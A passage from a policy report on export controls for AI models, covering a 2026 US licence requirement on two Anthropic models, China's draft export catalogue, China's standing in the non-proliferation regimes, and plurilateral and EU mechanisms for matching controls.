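According to Mayer Brown's article on Mondaq, the Commerce Department claimed authority under both the rule on diversion to foreign military intelligence and a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on "emerging or foundational technologies" essential to national security. The firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for fearing diversion to foreign intelligence services, but it finds no precedent for requiring a licence worldwide on that ground.

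Mayer Brown also offers a narrower reading, in which Commerce wanted to control the models' offensive output rather than assert power over AI models in general. If so, the letter restricted much more than that aim required, since it also stopped a Canadian company from using Fable 5 to summarise contracts.

The 2018 Act directs the secretary of state to propose that the relevant regimes list any technology the government identifies as emerging or foundational. There is no public sign that American officials drafted a proposal based on the letter, and they had little time to do so before they withdrew the letter.

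Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued on 23 June, asked a court to void the letter and forbid its enforcement. Commerce withdrew the letter a week later, which may have left the court with nothing to decide. No ruling on the merits appears to be public, so American developers still do not know whether the government can lawfully issue another letter like it.

Rasser also notes that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026, after the company sought limits on how its models could be used, and that a senior Pentagon official had publicly called Amodei "a liar". He writes that some would therefore see the June letter as retaliation, though his own argument does not depend on that theory. Amazon's report gives a more direct explanation of the timing, but a security worry and personal hostility could both have played a part.

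### From partial exemption to withdrawal

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It did not exempt Fable 5. Anthropic said the government had approved Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore became available again first. This makes sense for computer security, because the people who defend a power grid need to find its flaws before attackers do. An exemption designed around biological weapons would presumably have covered vaccine laboratories.

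Commerce ended the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic announced the same day that it would begin restoring access on 1 July (announcement reproduced in Willison, 2026). The models had been unavailable to most users for 18 days.

The National Law Review reports that Fable 5 returned with additional safeguards. In late July Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions, although Commerce had lifted the licence requirement a month before. That limit presumably rested on an understanding between the company and the government, since export law no longer imposed it. OpenAI also reportedly accepted government approval of certain customers. Such arrangements let officials influence who gets a new model without having to define the model in law,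 but an export-control regime could not adopt them as an entry on its control list. They also depend on the developers being based in the country, and most regime members do not host these developers.

### Reactions outside the United States

President Macron of France raised the shutdown with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI at a lunch during the G7 summit in June. He warned that if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off ...", it would damage both the economies that build on American AI and the American companies.

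His complaint is relevant to whether allies would accept a common control. Members of a regime usually let one another buy listed items fairly freely, but the June letter treated users in France and Canada the same way as users in China. A French official would have good reason to refuse a regime entry that did the same, even if it defined the model better.

Foreign customers can also switch to Chinese models. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which the National Law Review describes as the first Chinese model to top a major coding leaderboard. Chinese models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many different models. That figure overstates how far the world has switched, because large companies often buy directly from a developer instead of using OpenRouter. But a hospital in Lyon that lost access to Fable 5 for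 18 days could reasonably want a model that nobody can withdraw.

Rasser argues that the main failure was procedural. The government relied on one technology company's claim about another company's product, which no independent party had publicly tested. He wants Congress to create an agency that reviews the security risks of AI models and has emergency powers suited to them, with a route to mutual recognition by allies. Critics would expect industry or politicians to capture such an agency, but Rasser replies that the present system is already open to capture because private claims can decide the outcome. His proposal could also help the export-control regimes, since members who doubt how much AI helps weapons makers might accept a finding that their own agencies had helped to check.

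### China's draft entries

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export (Announcement No. 48). Of these, 23 concern AI, five biomedicine and 12 solar power.

The catalogue is separate from China's two lists of dual-use items. According to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), one part lists technologies banned from export, and a much longer part lists restricted technologies, which need an export licence. China has used the catalogue to protect commercial strengths before. In 2020 it added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over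 key tech* (2026). In July 2025 it added technologies for making lithium-ion batteries.

Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) reports that six of the new AI entries would be prohibitions and 17 would be restrictions. The prohibitions would cover certain technology for using AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and agents intended mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government systems. The restrictions would include AI-assisted tools for discovering software vulnerabilities, some chip designs, and methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips.

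The entry on large models is the closest to the American weights rule. It covers weights, source code and other core technology if the model passes any one of three tests:

- The developer used at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten on specified public evaluations at the time of export.

By the usual formula, a model that uses all of its two trillion parameters for every token reaches 10<sup>26</sup> operations after about 8.3 trillion tokens, roughly half of what Meta used for Llama 3.1. The parameter test therefore adds little to the compute test for such models. But a model that used only 50 billion of its two trillion parameters at a time would need about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train on 20 trillion tokens. The parameter test would cover this model even though it used only 6% of the compute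 threshold. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* names Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as models with more than two trillion parameters.

The top-ten test compares a model with its rivals. If other companies released better models between March and September, an exporter might need a licence in March but not in September, even though the weapons uplift from its model would be the same.

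Two other entries apply to models based on their training data. China would prohibit exports of large models that provide services after training on the country's "core data", and would restrict those trained on "important data". Chinese regulators define important data broadly, as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the important-data entry does not cover a model if such data make up no more than 0.1% of its training data and it meets several other conditions, such as not reproducing the data in its answers. Data that anyone can lawfully obtain in public do not count. These entries might cover a model trained on confidential Chinese records of dangerous pathogens, but drafters seem to have written them mainly to stop secrets from leaving the country in a model's weights.

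The entry most relevant to biological weapons is in the draft's biomedical section and does not mention AI. It would prohibit the export of certain techniques for giving pathogens new abilities by modifying them genetically or passing them repeatedly through hosts or cells. The ministry says such technology directly affects human health and national biosecurity, in answers published in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The draft does not apply a similar test to AI models' capabilities with pathogens.

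### Which uses count as exports

The ministry's answers turn on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) applies this to the usual ways of selling a model:

- **Remote use.** A foreign customer can use a restricted model through a programming interface, a website or an app without the developer needing a licence.
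- **Small models on a device.** "Lightweight" deployment on a user's own phone or computer is also free, though the ministry has not defined the word.
- **A copy abroad.** The developer needs a licence to install the model on a customer's servers in another country. If it uses its own overseas cloud, the licence may be automatic.
- **Open release.** The draft exempts technology that is already public. The first release of a covered model is a different matter, and the developer would have to use an automatic licence.

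China's proposed rules treat open releases differently from American law, which lets a developer publish most software without telling anyone. Under automatic licensing, exports will be able to go ahead once they are registered, according to the English version of the ministry's statement in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Registration would probably delay the release of a successor to Kimi K3 only slightly. But Chinese officials would know about the release beforehand, and they could later decide that a particular kind of model no longer qualifies for automatic licensing.

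The exclusion for remote use suits Chinese companies that want to keep selling abroad. But a foreign weapons maker could also keep querying a restricted Chinese model, as long as the weights stayed in China. Reuters reported in July that officials were discussing limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The October draft contains no such limits.

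### The duty to register

One requirement in Announcement No. 48 took effect on the day of publication. Until the revised catalogue enters into force, anyone exporting a technology listed in the draft must first register the transfer on a government website. This requirement applies to selling ownership abroad, licensing technology in China for use abroad, and handing control of it to a foreign owner. It also applies to transfers that had started but not finished by 16 October.

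Exporters must give the names of both parties, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value, according to etnet's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). Exporters decide for themselves whether a technology is on the draft list. Registration is a filing, so they do not have to wait for approval, but they must still obtain any licence that existing law requires.

If Alibaba agreed to give an Indonesian bank a copy of a closed model with three trillion parameters, it would have to register the deal under current rules and would need a licence under the draft. Neither requirement seems to apply if the bank only sends questions to a server in China. It is less clear whether a developer must register before publishing weights under an open licence, which lets foreigners use the technology but names no recipient.

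A register of this kind could also help other governments, which know little about who asks for advanced weights. A few months of filings would show which countries and companies request them. China has not said it will publish the results.

Comments on the draft closed on 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still describes the entries as proposals, and no final catalogue appeared to be public by then. Meanwhile, the ministry has used its dual-use powers to require export licences from 29 December for certain robots and their software, including systems for training AI models, according to UA.News' *China to restrict robot exports from December 29* (2026).

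### The three measures compared

| | US weights rule, January 2025 | US letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Chinese draft on large models, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Weights of advanced closed models | Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | Weights, source code and other core technology |
| Threshold | 10<sup>26</sup> training operations | None; the letter named the models | 10<sup>26</sup> operations, two trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking |
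| Remote access | Not controlled | Licence needed for every foreign person | Not controlled |
| Open weights | Exempt | Not addressed; both models were closed | Exempt if already public; automatic licence proposed for a first release |
| Stated purpose | To limit weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and surveillance | To prevent misuse of cyber capabilities | To prevent misuse and keep AI under human control |
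| Status in early December 2026 | Rescinded after BIS declined to enforce it | Withdrawn after 18 days | Draft, with registration already compulsory |

These measures have little to do with biological weapons. If a private laboratory trained a closed version of Evo 2 on the viruses that Evo 2's developers left out, the model would be far too small for the American rule or for either numerical test in the Chinese draft. It might be among the world's best at designing viruses, but the top-ten test would cover it only if the specified evaluations measured this ability. The June letter applied only to two named models. A weapons programme could have bought the weights without a licence under any of the three measures, unless officials knew enough about the buyer to use a catch-all control.

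### A common text or national advantage

The American rule and the Chinese draft share some wording that a regime could use. Both control weights, set a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, do not restrict remote use, and exempt models that are already public. Two rival governments made these choices 21 months apart, which suggests officials find them workable in principle. A regime entry could require a licence for "the weights of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, unless published", which would mean the same thing in both countries.

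Few other countries would have anything to license under an AI model entry in a regime's control list. The National Law Review cites estimates that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for advanced AI and, by one count, all 50 top-ranked foundation models. For most other governments in a regime, the entry would only make a foreign product harder to buy. Before agreeing to it, they would want a guarantee of free trade among members and evidence that the entry prevented something dangerous.

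Malicious code may be a more promising subject, since both governments have now said they fear AI-assisted attacks on critical systems. China's entry describes a harmful function, which would be easier to build on than a model's size. But the entry applies to attacks on critical infrastructure, defence and core government systems, and the Chinese wording suggests that its drafters had China's own systems in mind. An American negotiator would want to protect American systems as well. The two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI in September, but neither has announced plans to discuss export rules there.

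The ministry says that the draft is routine and not aimed at any country, but other evidence suggests that its purpose is industrial policy. The same announcement restricts solar technology, in which China leads the world. The ministry also promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are "not advanced" or outdated. That rule is better suited to protecting a lead than to reducing danger, because an outdated model can still help a weapons maker. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reports that in July people involved in the ministry's consultations said regulators wanted to stop the West from buying advanced technology and leading start-ups.

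Chinese commentators have been fairly open about this aim. HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026) welcomes the draft as a way to protect the country's core assets and gain leverage against American chip controls. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), analysts mention national security alongside the outflow of core technologies. The bans on pathogen techniques and malicious code fit the ministry's safety argument much better than the rest of the list.

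American policy also mixes security and commercial motives. The weights rule cited weapons of mass destruction as a concern but sorted countries largely by their ties to the United States, and the next administration dropped it partly because it would have burdened American companies. Commercial advantage is a poor explanation for the June letter, which responded to a specific security report and hurt the American company that received it.

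On balance, the weights rule and the Chinese draft restrict who may hold a leading model more than what anyone can build with one. China's prohibition on exporting techniques for modifying pathogens would be a more useful precedent for a regime concerned with biological weapons, because it specifies the dangerous activity. Australia Group members could extend such wording to AI models designed to plan the same modifications, though they would still have to agree on a test for identifying these models.

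## China's place outside most of the regimes

Chinese companies supply many of the leading open-weight models, but of the four regimes, China belongs only to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. If one of the other three listed AI models, Chinese companies could go on selling or giving away models that companies in member states would need a licence to export.

### One successful application and three stalled ones

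During the Cold War, Western export controls targeted China as well as the Soviet bloc. China Kennisnetwerk (2026), a Dutch research network, describes how governments later used such controls to curb weapons proliferation and, more recently, to wage economic warfare. China's own controls were weak in the early 1980s. China began to restrict exports of sensitive chemicals, biological agents and missile technology in the mid-to-late 1990s, according to Huang's *Bridging the gap* (2012).

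SIPRI wrote in April 2026 that Western governments regarded China as a proliferator until the early 2000s. Better regulations and fairly stable relations with the United States then helped China join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. In 2010 China planned to supply Pakistan with two more reactors. The group's guidelines normally require buyers to accept international safeguards on all their nuclear sites, which Pakistan does not do. China said that an agreement from before 2004 covered the sale. Other members could protest, but the group had no power to stop it.

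China also applied to the MTCR in 2004. According to a government white paper published by China Daily, it already had missile export regulations that drew on other countries' practice. But every partner had to agree to its admission, and some doubted that Chinese companies had stopped helping missile programmes in countries such as Iran and North Korea. SIPRI reported in June 2026 that China's applications to the Australia Group and Wassenaar had stalled over similar concerns, and that China then lost interest in joining. All three applications are still pending.

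Besides China's vote, members had to consider how its presence would affect information sharing. Australia Group participants, for example, meet regularly to share assessments of particular countries and of illicit buying. They would have been reluctant to discuss a suspected Chinese supplier with Chinese officials in the room.

### What China copies and what it adds

China passed a general Export Control Law in 2020 and detailed regulations on dual-use items in 2024. Together they merged scattered control lists and made them more precise, which brought them closer to the lists of Wassenaar and the other regimes. Chinese officials could therefore adopt a regime's AI entry with little legal difficulty if they wanted to.

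China's export controls have gone well beyond those of the regimes. Since 2023 China has required licences for a growing range of critical materials, including some that other governments do not consider dual-use. Where a regime lists a mineral only above a certain purity, China's control can be broader. China also claims authority over foreign companies that re-export Chinese items, a practice it criticised when only the United States did it.

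The main doubt is how long a Chinese control would last. In October 2025 China extended its controls on some critical materials to foreign re-exporters, then suspended the measure for a year after a deal between the Chinese and American presidents. China could drop an AI control in the same way during a trade negotiation. SIPRI found that the Trump administration had also used American controls as bargaining chips with China. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings, so continued American attention to the regimes is not assured either.

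### The "peaceful uses" resolutions

China bases its objection to the regimes on the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties. Each recognises that its parties may take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. China argues that a self-selected group of suppliers infringes this right when it decides what everyone else may buy. According to the white paper in China Daily (2021), the United Nations should play the central role in balancing non-proliferation against peaceful uses. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has called for a "non-discriminatory" export control order.

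In 2021 China took the argument to the UN General Assembly with a resolution on "Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security". The text published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) lists 26 co-sponsors besides China, including Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved it by 75 votes to 55 with 43 abstentions, according to the United Nations. China has since submitted three more versions. SIPRI (2024) compared the first three and counted the votes in favour in the full Assembly.

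| Year | Votes in favour | What the text said about controls |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 78 | Noted with concern that "undue" restrictions hindered peaceful trade |
| 2022 | 94 | Said that such restrictions persisted and that the regimes should be open to all states |
| 2024 | 105 | Said that the restrictions were increasing, but asked only for regimes that were "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates" |

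The General Assembly adopted the fourth resolution in early December 2026. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported another large majority but gave no figures. The foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, linked the resolution to AI, saying such technologies were advancing quickly while the gap between rich and poor countries widened. The resolution urges states to avoid restrictions that conflict with their international obligations, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet. China could cite this language against a regime that listed AI models.

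The 2024 text may have gained support partly because it asked less of the regimes. Fifteen states that had not supported the 2022 resolution, including Brazil, Colombia and Botswana, voted for the 2024 text, while four earlier supporters did not. Brazil's switch was awkward for the regimes because Brazil was just finishing its terms as chair of both the MTCR and the nuclear group. Argentina, a member of all four regimes, moved from abstaining to voting against.

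Support for China's position varies between the regimes. Brockmann found that no Australia Group member voted for any of the first three resolutions, though India abstained each time. Russia and South Africa, which belong only to the other three regimes, voted for all three resolutions. A sponsor of an AI control would therefore find the least sympathy for China's argument in the Australia Group, the regime most concerned with biological weapons.

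General Assembly resolutions do not bind the regimes, and by late 2024 SIPRI saw few signs that the resolutions had affected the regimes' substantive work. The greater risk is among non-members, many of which copy the regimes' control lists voluntarily. A government that has voted three times to condemn "undue" controls may hesitate to copy a new control on AI.

### The regimes' reply

New Zealand, a member of the regimes, has repeatedly voted against the resolutions. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade explained the 2024 vote by saying that the text would undermine export control regimes that serve shared non-proliferation aims. Other members argue that the regimes help outsiders by giving them free control lists and guidance, and by making suppliers more willing to trust foreign buyers.

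The members' legal case is fairly strong. The treaties recognise a right to take part in exchange, but they do not oblige any country to hand over a particular technology. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, for example, recipients of sensitive nuclear technology should have effective safeguards. Since 2004, Security Council Resolution 1540 has also required every state, including China, to maintain export controls against weapons of mass destruction, but it does not require them to use the regimes' lists.

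The economic case is less certain. Some members say there is no evidence that export controls measurably hold back development, and they cite studies finding that countries with such controls trade more in advanced technology. The causation could run the other way, since a country that already makes sensitive goods has more reason to control them. The studies also cover trade in items that are already controlled, so they are weak evidence of how a licence requirement for a general-purpose chatbot would affect, for example, a hospital in Zambia.

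China has a better point about admission. The Australia Group publishes its membership criteria, which include good standing under the biological and chemical weapons treaties, an effective licensing system and some role in making or trading listed items. But a country that meets every criterion still needs the consent of all the members to join.

Many of the resolutions' supporters are probably less interested in the regimes than in sanctions and individual governments' controls, as SIPRI suggests. SIPRI also reports that some Western states have accused China of reacting mainly to American restrictions on chips. That may explain why China raised the subject in 2021, but it does not address the concerns of a developing country that has no dispute over chips and simply wants laboratory equipment.

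### How far Chinese and open-weight models trail

Export controls by the current members would keep a capability from foreign buyers only until a supplier not bound by those controls provided it. According to a National Law Review article, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the US government, judged in May 2026 that China's DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models. In July, CAISI found Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 comparable overall to Claude Opus 4.6, which the article describes as about six months older.

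Two other organisations have estimated broader gaps. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In a December 2025 report, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the gap between open-weight and closed models at four to eight months.

These figures differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI averages over several years and includes closed Chinese models, the British figure includes open models from any country, and CAISI compared individual products. The gap also depends on which dates are used. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 about four months later, in mid-June. Counting to CAISI's verdict in July gives about five months. The article's figure of six months is hard to reconcile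 with either count.

The choice of tests can change the result even more. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 overtook Claude Fable 5 on a major coding leaderboard about five weeks after Fable 5 came out. A developer can train a model to score highly on well-known tests, so evaluators who use unpublished questions may find a larger gap. None of these comparisons measures how much a model helps with weapons development. A model that has caught up in programming could still be well behind in virology, or it could be better at virology than its general rank if its developer trained it on more biological data.

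Foreign users may face almost no delay in getting biological design tools. Evo 2's developers published its weights, so users abroad did not have to wait for a Chinese equivalent.

### What a delay of four to eight months is worth

Suppose a regime controls both the weights and remote use of a new closed model from the day of its release. If a comparable model appears for download four to eight months later, that is how long the control has delayed access. Claude Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, so on these figures an open-weight model of similar general ability would appear between October 2026 and February 2027.

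A control has to be in place before a downloadable equivalent of the model is released. Wassenaar's procedure alone takes at least nine months, so governments that start drafting only after they see what a model can do will probably be too late. A control-list entry with a standing threshold avoids this problem, as does an emergency order like the June letter to Anthropic.

Delaying access does not set a weapons programme back by the same amount, because its staff can work without the model in the meantime. Suppose the model would make them *s* times as fast, and the control keeps it from them for *D* months. They work at their old pace for those months and at the faster pace afterwards. As long as the project lasts longer than *D*, they finish later than they would have with immediate access by:

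*D* × (1 − 1/*s*)

| What the model does for the programme | Setback from a 4-month delay | Setback from an 8-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the work 1.25 times as fast | 0.8 months | 1.6 months |
| Makes the work twice as fast | 2 months | 4 months |
| Makes possible a step that the staff must complete before doing anything else | 4 months | 8 months |

The formula assumes the model speeds up all the work equally. But laboratory work may take up most of a biological project, in which case a model that only gives advice would save less time. No public study provides a value of *s* for a real weapons programme.

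Such a short delay is useful mainly when defenders can act during it. If a model is good at finding software flaws, companies with early access can fix many of those flaws within four months. Firms that sell synthetic DNA could use the same period to check whether their screening catches sequences that the new model designs, and update it if it doesn't. Eight months is too short to develop, test and stockpile a vaccine for most threats. A government that restricts a model without planning how to use the delay will face much the same danger when a downloadable version appears.

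Export controls would probably delay a weapons programme's access to dangerous AI capabilities for longer if China took part. Stanford University's AI Index, as National Law Review cites it, lists 59 notable models from American organisations in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and no more than eight from any other country. France's Mistral is the only company outside the United States and China that observers consistently call near-frontier, and its flagship model still trails. If the American and Chinese governments both restricted a dangerous capability, including in open releases, a weapons programme might have to wait much longer for another supplier.

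China's influence also extends to other countries' models that are built on Chinese ones. Alibaba's Qwen models are the base for roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think model on Qwen, and Singapore has moved its national model to a Qwen base. A Chinese control on future Qwen releases would therefore affect developers in many countries that have no AI controls, although those developers could keep the versions they already have.

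### Four ways to include China

China could take part in an AI control without joining another regime. The main options differ in who must consent and what China would commit to.

| Option | Who has to agree | What China would take on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full membership | China and every existing member | The regime's lists, guidelines and exchange of information | China would gain a veto |
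| Unilateral adherence | China alone | A political promise to follow the guidelines and lists | Nobody checks compliance |
| Parallel national controls | Each government separately | Its own legal text, close to the others' | Texts may diverge, or one side may suspend its own |
| Bilateral agreement | China and the United States | Whatever the two negotiate | Other suppliers are not bound |

Full membership is the hardest to achieve. Australia Group members must agree to consider a country's application before it is formally submitted, then reach consensus again to admit the country. SIPRI's June 2026 paper suggests reviewing China's pending applications in the hope of drawing its controls back towards the common lists, but acknowledges that this is "highly challenging" at present. Timing would also matter for AI, because members could agree on a control-list entry more easily before China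 had a veto.

Adherence would avoid that problem, since China would have no vote. According to Brockmann, an Australia Group adherent gets briefings on list changes and help in applying them, but no automatic route to membership. Some governments regard this as second-class status, and China has more reason than most to refuse rules it had no part in writing. One precedent is also discouraging. In the 1990s China promised the United States it would observe the MTCR's original guidelines, but American officials later accused Chinese companies of supplying missile parts to Pakistan.

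Parallel controls look the most practical for now. China already follows much of the regimes' wording, although it does not belong to three of them, and its October 2026 draft shares some features with the withdrawn American rule on model weights. Each government could adopt a narrow control-list entry on models for enhancing pathogens and present it as a national decision. Exporters and researchers in both countries could compare the published texts, but outsiders would find it harder to tell whether officials actually refused licences.

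A bilateral agreement could go further by committing both sides to notify each other before changing their controls. They could discuss one in their new dialogue on advanced AI. But China would find it harder to defend at the United Nations, because two large suppliers would be deciding between themselves what the rest of the world may obtain, much as China says the regimes do. A limit confined to biological weapons, which almost every state has renounced by treaty, would be easier for China to explain to its supporters than a limit on advanced models in general.

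### The nuclear group and India's application

The United States, Russia and China all belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so an AI entry there would bind the United States and China, which have most of the leading developers. China has used its vote in the group to block India from joining.

India has nuclear weapons and never signed the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which the Nuclear Suppliers Group normally expects its members to support. In September 2008 the group exempted India from its main condition for nuclear trade, at the urging of the United States. China had reservations but did not block the decision. India applied for membership in May 2016, as did Pakistan, which is also outside the treaty.

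At the plenary in Seoul that June, most members were reportedly willing to admit India. China wanted them to agree first on criteria for admitting any country outside the treaty, which would have kept Pakistan's application under consideration alongside India's. Several other members, reportedly including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, were concerned about weakening the treaty. The members agreed only to continue the discussion, and ten years later India is still not a member.

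Over the next two years India joined the MTCR, Wassenaar and the Australia Group, none of which includes China. India's admission to those groups but not to the Nuclear Suppliers Group is strong evidence that China's vote mattered, but India's refusal to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty was also a more direct obstacle there than in the other groups. China had a principled argument against admitting India, but it also had a close partner in Pakistan and a rival in India, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much each of these influenced its position.

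Technical work continued during the dispute, and the group agreed on its new heavy-water controls in 2023, seven years into the deadlock. China seems able to hold out for a decade over membership while accepting changes to what the group controls. Adding an entry on software that simulates part of a nuclear explosive is closer to a change to the control list than to a membership decision. It would cost Chinese companies little, and China has its own reasons to prevent new nuclear-armed neighbours.

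China would have more reason to object to a broader AI entry, because it would affect the industry that China is trying to protect. By the earlier rough formula, a proposal has a 38% chance of passing if every member objects 2% of the time. If Russia and China each object 20% of the time instead, the chance falls to 25%. If China objects only when Russia does, the chance falls to 32%, so China's veto reduces the chance less the more closely the two governments agree.

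China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but the group's mandate covers nuclear weapons, so its members could reasonably refuse to discuss a model that designs viruses, even if China and the United States were cooperating well. To control biological tools, the two governments would have to match their controls outside the group, or the Australia Group's members would have to persuade China to follow a list it has no vote on.

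## Controls agreed by smaller groups of states

Governments can match their export controls without a decision by any regime. Each government adds the same item to its own law, and its exporters then need a licence to send that item abroad. Lawyers call these matching rules plurilateral controls. The United States and several allies adopted them in 2024 for quantum computers and chipmaking equipment, after Russia reportedly blocked such entries in the Wassenaar Arrangement. No group of states appears to have adopted matching controls for AI models, but the procedures for doing so now exist.

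### The national controls of 2024

In 2023 Spain added quantum computing and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) to its export-control list, and the Netherlands added chipmaking equipment, according to the European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024). According to CSIS's timeline, France followed in February 2024, Britain in March, Canada in June and Italy in July. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan introduced new measures on consecutive days in early September, and Norway did so in October.

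Officials had settled much of the technical content beforehand. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024) says that partners had reached "broad technical agreement" on the items. SIPRI reports that states were adopting controls on items that members had already proposed and discussed in Wassenaar. The veto prevented a common decision, but the other members could still use the drafting work.

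Norway said that states copy one another's controls because a control works only if as many countries as possible introduce it.

### How the American exception rewards matching rules

The American rule took effect on 6 September 2024. It put the new items in a separate "900 series" of the US control list and required a licence to export them to any country, but it also created a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls for countries that had adopted equivalent controls on the same items.

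Suppose a company in Colorado wants to sell a quantum computer abroad. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions; Implementation of Controls on Advanced Technologies* (2024), the outcome depends on the buyer's country:

| Buyer's country | What the company needs |
|---|---|
| Has an equivalent control on quantum computers | No licence application |
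| A close partner without an equivalent control | A licence, which officials presume they will grant |
| Most other countries | A licence, which officials consider case by case |
| China, Russia and others in the restricted groups | A licence, which officials presume they will refuse |

A close partner gains fairly little from matching the control, since officials would probably have approved the sale anyway, but its companies avoid the time and uncertainty of an application. A country outside the favoured group gains more, because it can then trade freely in that item without case-by-case review.

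Eligibility also depends on the item. CSIS counted 24 controlled technologies and eleven eligible countries in late 2024, and not every country qualified for every technology. A government that copied the quantum entry but not the chipmaking entry would get the exception only for quantum items. BIS decides whether a foreign control has "equivalent technical parameters" and publishes the results in a table on its website.

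Barker, in *Commerce Implements Export Controls on Semiconductor, Additive Manufacturing, and Quantum Computing Items*, calls the result a new plurilateral control regime. However, it lacks some features of the older regimes. The eligibility test compares countries' control lists and gives little weight to how they decide licence applications, so a partner could list the same items and then approve nearly every sale. Members of the missile regime at least have to consult a partner that has already refused the same export.

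The Export Control Reform Act still requires the United States to propose controls on these technologies to the relevant regime, but these proposals have little effect in Wassenaar as long as Russia objects.

### The European route around the veto

The EU's common list of dual-use items, Annex I of its dual-use regulation, normally takes its entries from the regimes. A Russian veto in Wassenaar could therefore keep an item off the list that applies in 27 countries. Member states could still control the item nationally, and since 2021 they have been able to apply one another's national controls by informing exporters that they need a licence. SIPRI calls these "transmissible controls".

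The Commission found in its January 2024 white paper that this arrangement was unlikely to produce uniform rules. It proposed adding the blocked items to Annex I and described two legal routes. One was ordinary legislation, which the European Parliament and the Council would have to pass jointly. The other was a delegated act, which the Commission adopts itself and which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission could use this second route only if the member states could confirm that they had committed internationally to controlling the items.

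In the Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on the White Paper on Export Controls* (May 2024), member governments called ordinary legislation "unsuitable" and asked for an analysis of whether a delegated act could add items "temporarily".

On 23 May 2025 the EU member states told the European Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, according to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025). The Commission adopted a new list on 8 September, and it took effect on 15 November. The Commission put entries that no regime had approved in a new "500 series" so that exporters can recognise them by their numbers.

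The member states accepted a second set of commitments on 15 April 2026. The resulting list, Delegated Regulation 2026/2288, has applied since 20 November. In both rounds, it took five to eight months to get from the governments' notice to binding law. The beginning was slower, with 16 months between the white paper and the first commitments.

The European Commission's power to amend the list ran for five years from 9 September 2021. The Commission argued for a tacit five-year extension in its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council*, dated 24 July 2026. Neither the Parliament nor the Council stopped the November list, so the power presumably continues.

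### The legal condition

The method rests on Article 17(1) of the dual-use regulation. Akin's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* quotes the provision, which lets the Commission amend the list to reflect commitments that member states have made "as members of the international non-proliferation regimes", as members of export control arrangements, or through treaties. This wording does not require the regime itself to have adopted the control, so EU governments could accept a commitment as Wassenaar members even though Wassenaar had not reached a decision.

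A company that lost business could dispute this reading by arguing that a promise among the 27 EU governments is not a commitment under the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has 42 members. Cyprus also complicates the reading, because the 2025 regulation says that all the EU member states had accepted the commitments "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", and Cyprus is not a member.

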